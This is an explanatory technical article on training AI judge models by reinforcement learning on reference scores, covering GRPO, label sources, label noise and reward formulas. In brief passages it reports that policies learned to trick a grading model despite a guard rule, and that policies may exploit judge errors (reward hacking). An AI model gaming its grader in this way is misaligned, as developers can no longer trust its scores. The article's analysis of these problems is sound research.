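# Training language models to judge other models' outputs by reinforcement learning on reference scores

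## What a generative reward model is and how reinforcement learning trains one

A generative reward model, usually called a judge for short, is a language model that writes an assessment of another model's output and then gives a score or a verdict. Developers use judges to measure the quality of a system's answers, to pick the best of several candidates, and to supply the reward when they train the system further. The policy is the model whose outputs the judge assesses, and the rationale is the judge's written reasons.

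A judge can itself be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. For a judge, the reward measures how well each judgment agrees with a reference score or reference verdict that already exists for the output being judged. The reference may come from experts, a known answer or a stronger model.

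### A wrong answer about a cable bill

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with nearly all the parts, using a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. Tim cancels a cable package that costs $60 a month. He takes Netflix for $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save?

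The policy's solution ignores the word "each", so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gives Tim's savings as 42 dollars instead of 34. The judge checks the solution step by step and marks the third step as incorrect. It calculates that the two services cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it, and finally answers "No" when asked whether the solution's answer is correct.

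The reference verdict for this solution is "incorrect", since 42 is not 34. The judge's verdict agrees, so under reinforcement learning this output would earn a reward of 1. Had the judge ended with "Yes", it would have earned 0, however careful its reasoning up to that point. A judge that wrote nonsense and then "No" would have earned 1. A reward that depends only on the final score or verdict in this way is an outcome-only reward. (Zhang and colleagues' own judge learned by imitating written examples, an older method.)

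A judge that gives graded scores can also be rewarded only for exact matches. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge for AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. The judge gives each video a score from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility and another for following the instruction, and it receives a reward of 1 only when its score exactly equals the human-verified one. In one example video, a robot gripper moves plausibly but fails to finish packing, and the human rating for following the instruction is 2. A judge that answered 3 would receive the same low reward as one that answered 5. Other reward designs give partial credit for scores close to the reference.

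### Scalar reward models and prompted judges

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more conventional model on the solution to the problem about Tim's cable bill. It produced no text, only an estimated probability of 0.999 that the solution was correct.

Models that return only a number are scalar reward models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction: developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in each of which a person has marked the better one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

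$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer the first response is 0.5. If the first response scores one point higher, the chance is 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 0.95. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which raises the score of the response people chose relative to the one they rejected.

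Only differences matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The formula also forces all preferences into one ranking. A scalar model cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas a judge that reads two responses together can, for better or worse. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, accordingly present the judge as the more general kind of preference model. (The verifier that returned 0.999 was a close relative of these models. Zhang and colleagues trained it to classify single solutions as correct or incorrect, without preference pairs.)

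A rationale lets the judge reason before it gives a verdict. It also allows repeated sampling: when Zhang and colleagues averaged over many rationales for the cable problem, the judge's probability that the solution was correct came to 0.0015. Judging this way is slower, because a scalar model only reads the response once while a judge has to generate a whole text. It is still somewhat disputed whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning settings. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on the benchmarks made for reward models. These findings can both hold, since the first compares models with the same base model on reasoning, and the second is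 about the field's standard tests in general.

An off-the-shelf model can also serve as a judge without further training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted such a model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, give a short explanation, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. A prompted judge can produce output that looks just like a trained judge's, but nobody has adjusted its weights towards a set of reference verdicts. *RightDiff* (2026) likewise sorts the systems it compares into prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models.

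### Judging one response or two

A pointwise judge scores one response alone, while a pairwise judge sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten responses make 45 pairs but need only ten single scores. They also note that single scores can miss a slight difference between two answers and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

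In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and a judge compares two responses. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", and response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge writes that A gives little detail, but chooses it because the user asked for two species and B names three. The same model, prompted to judge but not trained for it, writes that B's list is more comprehensive.

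Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, write the pairwise task down formally. Each training item contains a prompt $x$, two responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a label $l$ that names the better one. The judge produces a rationale $c$ and a verdict $\hat{l}$, and the standard reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rationale $c$ does not appear in the reward. A judge can also earn the reward by chance, since guessing between two verdicts succeeds half the time. On a five-point scale with evenly spread reference scores, guessing would succeed one time in five.

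Some judges both score and rank responses. The one described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model designed primarily for Indian languages, gives each of two responses a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

### The reference score and the reference answer

The policy was asked to solve the cable problem, whose reference answer is 34. The reference verdict on the policy's solution is "incorrect". Training compares the judge's verdict with the reference verdict, which the judge does not see while grading. Only some judges' prompts include the reference answer.

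Seeing a reference solution makes grading much easier. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then the strongest model available, grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of the 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and showing it a reference solution cut them to 3. GPT-4 could solve one of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it.

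Models have become far better at mathematics since that 2023 result, but the pattern has lasted. Sun and colleagues found that the judges they tested gave wrong verdicts on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems that the same models could solve. With the correct answer in the prompt, all of them reached about 95% accuracy. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the reference answer, and eleven of their twelve models lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The twelfth was a very small model that scored below chance with or without the reference answer.

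A judge can be useful even when the right answer is known, because programs are poor at comparing answers that vary in form. On Yan and colleagues' test, a widely used rule-based checker was right 85.6% of the time on numerical answers but only 51.6% of the time on free text, where a coin toss would give 50%. For this reason, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives judges the reference answer and applies them to a range of subjects. These judges compare a response with the reference, while a judge without it must solve the problem or find the fault itself, so accuracy figures from one setting do not apply to the other. An essay or a piece of advice usually has no reference answer, but people can still give it a reference score.

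### From prompting to online reinforcement learning

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given only a prompt, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Other groups were already fine-tuning judges that year, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J as examples.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained judges by next-token prediction, the ordinary way to train a language model, on rationales that ended in "Yes" or "No". A language model wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, so many poor rationales pass this filter. To address this, the researchers showed the writing model a reference solution so that it could find the real error, then left that solution out when they trained the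 judge. When the trained judge picked among several solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. These models are long out of date, but any reward based only on the outcome can still reward lucky guesses.

Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on its own rationales. They sampled assessments from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used them in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the model on the rationales that had led to the right verdict. This did not measurably improve accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which was 67.4%, against 67.75% for the same model with only a prompt. Second, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of one relative to the other. They trained the model to prefer rationales that led to the right verdict over ones that led to a wrong verdict, and accuracy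 reached 73.9%, level with a Bradley–Terry model.

Online reinforcement learning, which groups began to apply to judges in 2025, keeps that contrast but samples new assessments from the current version of the judge at every step. The judge therefore trains on the mistakes it is making now, whereas DPO usually trains on texts collected beforehand. Sun and colleagues cite RM-R1 and RRM as early examples of the online method. By late 2026 it was routine enough to serve as one stage among several. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their video judge on written examples and then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Over both stages, the judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.401 to 0.719.

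### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of these judges learn with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made it widely known. For one input, the judge produces a group of $G$ rollouts, each a complete rationale with its verdict. A program compares every verdict with the reference and assigns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which expresses how much better it did than its group:

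$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. To keep the model from changing too much, GRPO limits how far any single update can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) and penalises drift from a frozen copy of the starting model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead.

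Suppose the judge assesses Tim's cable bill eight times, and three rollouts end in "No" and five in "Yes". The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation for $k$ correct rollouts as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, here $\sqrt{15}/8 \approx 0.484$. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Other splits of the eight give other values:

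| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0 | none | none |

When few rollouts in a group succeed, each success has a large effect on the update, but when all of them get the same reward, none differs from the average and the group has no effect. If the judge succeeds on an input with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts get the same 1-or-0 reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the judge is right half the time and about 43% when it is right nine times in ten, so a judge trained on this reward has less to learn from as it improves. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* picked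 the same side in every rollout in 78% of its groups. Its developers had added a finer reward for accurate scores, which still varied a little within those groups, and they left out the division by the standard deviation to avoid magnifying tiny differences.

Other researchers also dispute that division. Lambert explains that it gives extra weight to inputs on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and that some researchers remove it because they consider this a bias. Removing it weakens the training signal from hard inputs that only one or two rollouts got right.

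*DeepSeekMath*'s formulation with a single reward at the end of each rollout gives every token in that rollout the same advantage. A judge's rationale therefore receives the same advantage as its verdict. The three rollouts that ended in "No" all get an advantage of +1.29 on every token, even if one found the mispriced bundle, another invented an error in a sound step, and the third guessed.

### What is verifiable about the reward

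Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because an automatic check produces the reward rather than a learned model. It first became common in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where, as *Crossing the Reward Bridge* points out, simple rules can check answers against well-structured references. GRPO uses whatever rewards the checker returns and, as Bay and Yearick write, "does not decide truth by itself".

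A program can check without error whether a judge's label matches the reference label, but it cannot check whether the reference label is right. How far to trust that label depends on its source, and sources vary widely even within one project. For part of their training set, Sun and colleagues used knowledge questions with checkable answers and had a rule-based program mark each response correct or incorrect. For open-ended tasks, they used preferences on which several human annotators had agreed. Ma and colleagues averaged the scores of three commercial models and had people review and revise the result. The reward depends only on whether the labels match, so it treats all of these reference labels alike, though any of them can contain errors. The judge then learns those errors, and a policy trained on its scores may exploit them (reward hacking).

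If someone had mislabelled the 42-dollar solution in the cable bill example as correct, the update would have been the same size but in the opposite direction. The five rollouts ending in "Yes" would have earned a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77, and the three ending in "No" would have had an advantage of −1.29.

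## Collecting the reference scores

Reference labels for judges come from experts, paid annotators, public votes, stronger models and known answers. Researchers can also construct a response that should be worse than another, so the pair needs no separate labeling. These sources differ widely in price and in the kinds of error they produce. How much the errors harm the judge depends largely on whether they are random or systematic.

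### Expert grades

A mathematical proof has no final answer to check against a key, so reliable grades usually require expert mathematicians. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a language model write proofs for them. The model's first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Experts then graded a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap received 0.

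Experts also need time to agree on how to grade. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded 108 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7 before the main work began, to find their disagreements and settle on a common approach. Two people then graded more than 40% of the solutions in the main datasets and resolved their differences by discussion.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) used a simpler scheme, in which human graders marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a justification. They could also flag a judgment as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of proofs. To speed up the work, OpenAI's o4-mini summarized each proof's possible problems without giving a verdict. To check whether these summaries biased the graders towards the model's opinions, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the human ones before and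 after introducing the summaries, and found no significant difference.

Expert labels for creative work are just as scarce. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters recorded only their choices, not their reasons.

### Preferences with written reasons

For general requests, developers more often pay annotators to compare two responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 such comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair, for a total of more than 121,000 judgments. They used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified each score in 10 to 50 words. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience in software engineering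 for the code.

For each pair, the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart. If five annotators gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the label would be 2, the rounded average of the first three, and the two annotators who preferred the other response would not affect it. Agreement between annotators was very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, so the figure overstates how much the annotators originally agreed.

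Annotators' instructions also affect what the labels measure. For code, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar reward model trained only on these comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts and guessing would give about 50%. The labels may still have been right, since they measured more than correctness.

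### Votes

Votes on public websites cost almost nothing to collect. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built 43,827 training pairs from a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Vote counts can mislead because older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the one with more votes had appeared later. They also required at least 10 votes per story and a clear difference between the two counts. The story with more votes was still the longer one in 65.25% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

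These steps made a large difference. When Fein and colleagues trained a small scalar model on 395,000 pairs chosen without the rule about posting times, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but were not corrected for length, accuracy reached 70%, but the model usually picked the longer story. The much smaller filtered set gave better results than either. Filtering cannot fix every problem, because people also upvote for social reasons and Reddit's users are not typical readers.

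### Scores from a stronger model

A strong model can grade far more responses than people can. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The grading prompt emphasised precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The scoring produced about 164,000 training examples. The model's reasoning was also available, so the researchers could train smaller judges to imitate it.

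In that experiment, gpt-oss-120b is the gold evaluator, so its scores are correct by definition. Outside such an experiment, its mistakes would become label errors. Liu and colleagues added a rule to the prompt to guard against responses written to trick the grader, but policies still learned to trick the grader.

Model labels can be cheap. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight judges match frontier models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. It is harder to know whether a particular label is right. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic proof grader whose average grades for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Its developers still recommend human verification of individual grades. A judge trains on those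 individual grades, including any errors that can cancel out in an average.

Collecting reference scores from several models reduces the influence of any one of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) uses several frontier models to score each response on a list of criteria, then takes the median score for each criterion. If three models give 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1, so the single 0 has no effect. But if two of the three give the same wrong score, the median is also wrong.

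Li and colleagues were stricter when they added to their screenwriters' labels, keeping a new pair of stories only if every model chose the same story in both response orders. However, one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had matched the screenwriters' choice in both orders on only about 1,400 of the roughly 4,000 original pairs. The added labels may therefore reflect the models' shared preferences more than screenwriters' taste.

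### Verdicts from known answers

A program can check a response against a reference answer with almost no compute, but this doesn't work for many questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* found that only 60.3% of its mathematics questions, and 45.4% of its questions from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could check. When two different models compared responses with the reference answers instead, their verdicts agreed closely (kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in the other subjects), though two models can agree on a wrong verdict.

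Mistakes in reference scores are common even in mathematics. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a dataset of answers that an earlier study had treated as entirely incorrect, and found that at least 16% of them were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Flawed solutions are also sometimes marked correct because, as Shao and colleagues point out, a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

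### Synthetic pairs in J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their judges on 22,000 pairs of responses without collecting any human preferences. About 17,000 pairs used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 used prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems.

For each WildChat prompt, the procedure was as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the user's instruction as a similar but altered one.
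2. The model responds to the altered instruction.
3. That response becomes the worse one in a pair for the original instruction.

Suppose a user asks for a three-day vegetarian meal plan, and the altered instruction asks for a three-day meal plan for athletes. The response to the altered instruction may be fluent, well organised and suitable for athletes, but it includes chicken. The other response answers the user's actual request, so the researchers can label it as better without asking anyone to compare the two. The label could be wrong if the alteration was so slight that both responses suit the original request equally well.

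For the MATH problems, a language model generates solutions, and a solution that does not reach the known answer is labeled the worse response. Some of these labels could be wrong for the reasons Zhu and Kang found, such as a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

A judge might learn to choose correctly in these pairs without learning much about quality in general. With the WildChat pairs, it could check only whether each response fits the details of the instruction. It would get little practice at comparing two responses that both do what the user asked when one contains a false claim. With the MATH pairs, it could solve the problem and compare final answers while ignoring the reasoning. If wrong solutions also tended to be longer, or to break off before the end, the judge could use those signs without doing any mathematics. J1's judges improved on tests built from other kinds of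 pairs, so they must have learned more than these shortcuts.

Such surface clues appear in RewardBench, a popular test for reward models. Wang and colleagues note that its better responses to mathematics prompts put the answer in a box, while the worse ones put it after a heading. A model could therefore choose correctly from the formatting alone. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained their judge, STEP-GRM, partly on pairs of programs in which one version contains a deliberately inserted bug. The makers of those pairs removed comments that gave the bug away, so that a judge would have to read the code.

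### Automatic labels for new proofs

As a policy improves, it makes subtler mistakes, and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first helped their experts by showing them several analyses of each proof from the judge. They then noticed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and automated the process:

1. The judge writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof, each with a score.
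2. For every analysis that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5), a model trained for this purpose, the meta-verifier, makes $m$ separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

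For example, suppose $n = 8$ and $k = 2$, and five analyses give the proof 1, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. If the checks confirm both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof may have a real fault, but fewer than $k$ analyses are confirmed, so the proof goes to an expert or is left out. If they reject all three reports of faults, the label is 1.

Repeated analyses help because a single analysis can easily miss an error. If each analysis independently has a 30% chance of finding a certain error, the probability that at least one of eight finds it is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

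However, the analyses are not really independent, since they come from the same model. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports the errors that remain in a simpler scheme, which accepts a proof only if all eight automatic checks find no error. Human graders disagreed with 8.7% of the acceptances and 18.1% of the rejections. Among proofs that passed all eight checks, 7.5% contained a substantive error. The unanimity rule also rejected good proofs, since people accepted 68.4% of the proofs that failed only one check.

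A labelling scheme can trade one error for the other. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that requiring unanimous votes gives higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the accepted proofs are sound, while a majority vote accepts more of the sound proofs. Neither rule helps with a fault that the model never detects. A proof with such a fault gets a label of 1, and the next version of the judge is then rewarded for missing the fault again.

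### Random errors

Suppose that a fraction $e$ of two-way labels are flipped, and that the flips have nothing to do with what the responses contain. A judge that is truly right with probability $p$ earns a reward of 1 in two situations: when both the judge and the label are right, and when both are wrong. Its average reward is therefore

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

The table compares a judge that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time.

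| Labels flipped | Average reward at 90% | Average reward at 70% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a more accurate judge still receives a higher average reward, so training still favors accuracy on average. With 20% of labels flipped, a perfect judge would receive an average reward of only 0.80, and its agreement with the labels would understate its accuracy.

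Flipped labels make learning less efficient. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves, for a related method that learns from comparisons, that flipping labels independently with probability $e$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2e$ without reducing the variance of each label. Training therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to get an equally clear signal, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

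Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result for GRPO when the two kinds of error have different rates. They define $J$ as 1 minus both the rate at which bad outputs get rewarded and the rate at which good outputs do not. If both rates equal $e$, then $J = 1-2e$. Their analysis predicts that errors only slow learning while $J$ is above 0, that learning stops at 0, and that the model gets worse below 0. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and artificially added errors to the rewards, it followed this pattern.

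### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose that 20 of 100 labels are wrong because the annotators preferred the worse response for its greater length. The error rate is still 20%. A judge that always picks the better response gets an average reward of 0.80. A judge that has learned when length sways annotators, and makes the same mistakes, gets 1.00. Training favours the second judge, although it picks the better response only 80% of the time.

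A judge can learn to predict label errors that follow a pattern. No judge could predict random flips, because nothing in the responses would show which labels were wrong. Over the whole set $J$ is 0.6, which looks safe, but on the 20 affected pairs it is −1. More data of the same kind does not help, since it repeats the same mistake. Neither does sampling more rollouts, because GRPO scores every rollout for a pair against the same wrong label.

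Wang and colleagues' results show that a reward model's preference for length can vary with its training data. They trained two scalar reward models from the same starting model, one on English comparisons and one on comparisons in other languages. Given two concise responses, both models chose the better one about 85% of the time. When the worse response was a longer version, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

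Zhu and Kang tested how wrong labels affect models trained to answer questions, whose reward, like a judge's, comes from comparing an output with a fixed label. With wrong answers generated by a model, accuracy dropped by 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. They also found and corrected human errors in 372 of 600 examples that asked for a database query. Models trained on the original set were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set. Zhu and Kang then tried several modified algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels, and none did notably better than ordinary GRPO. Methods that correct for noise typically assume that errors are random and that their rate is known, but real errors depend on the question.

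### Preparing the data

Some patterns are easy to remove before training. If the better response came first in 60% of pairs, a judge could score 0.60 by always choosing the first. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this by including every pair in both orders, so the better response comes first exactly half the time. A judge trained this way can still give different verdicts on the two versions of a pair. Compared with training on one random order, training on both orders raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that an 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 36.6% to 42.0%, but it made almost no difference on another test.

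Scores for single responses also need balancing. People accepted 37.8% of the textbook proofs in differential geometry and 55.4% of those in probability. A judge trained on such data could gain some reward just by being stricter in differential geometry. Developers can reduce this effect by choosing a similar proportion of good proofs for each subject, much as Fein and colleagues did for story length.

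Developers also select pairs by difficulty, so that fewer groups of rollouts earn identical rewards. Chen and colleagues began with about 109,000 pairs on which a large model's preference matched the existing label. After some initial fine-tuning, they had their judge assess each remaining pair eight times, kept the pairs it got right two to six times, and sampled 5,000 of these for reinforcement learning. If the judge's true success rate on a pair is 25% or 75%, about 10% of groups of eight rollouts will have identical rewards. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate, so a pair that the judge gets right 90% of the time still has a 19% chance of passing the filter.

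Filtering by difficulty also affects label errors. A pair that the judge gets "wrong" in all eight attempts may be very hard or mislabeled, and this filter removes it either way. The remaining pairs probably include many whose two responses are close in quality, where people's labels are least reliable. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that errors near ties do limited damage as long as clear comparisons keep almost their full weight, but a filter that discards the clear comparisons weakens that protection.

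## Choosing the reward for agreement

Training a judge requires a formula that compares its score with the reference score and returns a reward. Some formulas reward only an exact match, some give partial credit for a near miss, and some check only whether the judge put two responses in the right order. When the judge can predict the reference score with certainty, giving that score gets the most reward under all of these formulas. If it is uncertain, the best answer can depend on the formula, and some formulas reward it for giving a score that is probably wrong.

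### Exact matches and partial credit

Under binary agreement, or exact match, the judge earns 1 if its score or verdict $\hat{s}$ equals the reference $s$, and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues use this reward for their pairwise judge. Shao and colleagues reward their proof judge by distance instead:

$$R_{\text{distance}} = 1 - |\hat{s} - s|$$

Their scale has three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, so a miss by one level earns 0.5 and a miss by two levels earns nothing. For whole-number scores from 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues use the squared error:

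$$R_{\text{squared}} = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A valid score earns a reward of 1 − (score − reference)²/81. The reward stays between 0 and 1 because 81 is the largest possible squared error. Any output without a valid score earns −1. If the reference score is 7, an answer of 6 earns 0.99, an answer of 4 earns 0.89 and an answer of 0 earns 0.40.

With only two possible verdicts, coded as 0 and 1, the three formulas give identical rewards, so the choice of formula matters only on scales with three or more levels.

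GRPO compares rollouts for the same input and divides by their standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward. An answer that misses by one point can therefore be penalized as much under the squared-error reward, where it earns 0.99, as under exact match, where it earns 0. For example, if the reference score is 7, and four rollouts answer 7 and four answer 6, the advantages are +1 and −1 under both rewards. The rewards differ more when no rollout is exactly right. If four rollouts answer 6 and four answer 3, all eight earn 0 under exact match, and the group provides no training signal. The squared-error reward gives partial credit, so the rollouts that answered 6 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Groups without an exact match are more common on long scales, so partial credit is more useful there.

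A reward can also add up several distances. Suppose a judge gives each of two responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). One reward for such a judge is

$$R = -\big(|\hat{h}_1 - h_1| + |\hat{h}_2 - h_2| + |\hat{k} - k| + 10F\big)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the reference helpfulness scores, $k$ is the reference ranking score, and the hats mark the judge's own scores. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect output earns 0, and a format error costs as much as ten points of scoring error.

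The ranking term detects mistakes that the helpfulness terms do not. If the reference helpfulness scores are 3 and 4, a judge that gives 4 and 3 and a judge that gives 2 and 5 are both off by two points in total. Only the ranking term distinguishes them, because the first judge has reversed the order of the responses.

### Rewards for the order of two scores

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, although their data contained only preferences between paired responses. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. The training program then compares the two scores and gives a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher. This removes the need to collect reference scores for single responses.

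The resulting scores have no fixed meaning, since scoring two responses 8 and 7 earns the same reward as scoring them 10 and 0. Ties do become less common, because equal scores earn nothing. On a test of correct and incorrect answers, Whitehouse and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter starting model gave both responses the same score in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 9.4% for the trained judge.

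With this reward, a good assessment can earn 0 because of a mistake in the other one. If the judge gives the better response a fair 6 and the worse one an inflated 8, both assessments earn 0. *CE-RM* (Hu, He et al., 2026) reduces this problem by sampling several assessments of each response. Each assessment of the preferred response earns the fraction of the other response's assessments that gave a lower score. Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 7 and 6, and the other gets 6.5 and 5. The 7 is higher than both and earns 1, while the 6 is higher than only the 5 and earns 0.5. Each assessment of the other response earns the fraction of the preferred response's assessments that gave a higher score, so the 5 earns 1 and the 6.5 earns 0.5.

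With one assessment per response, this reward is again all or nothing. Hu and colleagues' judge averaged 73.6 over five tests in this setup, and 77.4 with two assessments per response. The second version also sampled 20 texts per training example instead of 12, so the finer reward may not explain the whole difference. Their scale runs from 0 to 10 in half points. In early trials with steps of 0.1, the scores often drifted from the evidence in the assessment.

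### What an uncertain judge should answer

Suppose that a judge has written its rationale and is still unsure of the reference score. Each reward then has its own best answer:

| Reward | Answer with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The most probable score |
| Absolute distance | The median score |
| Squared error | The mean score, or the allowed score nearest to it |
| Order of two scores | Any pair of scores that puts the probably better response first |

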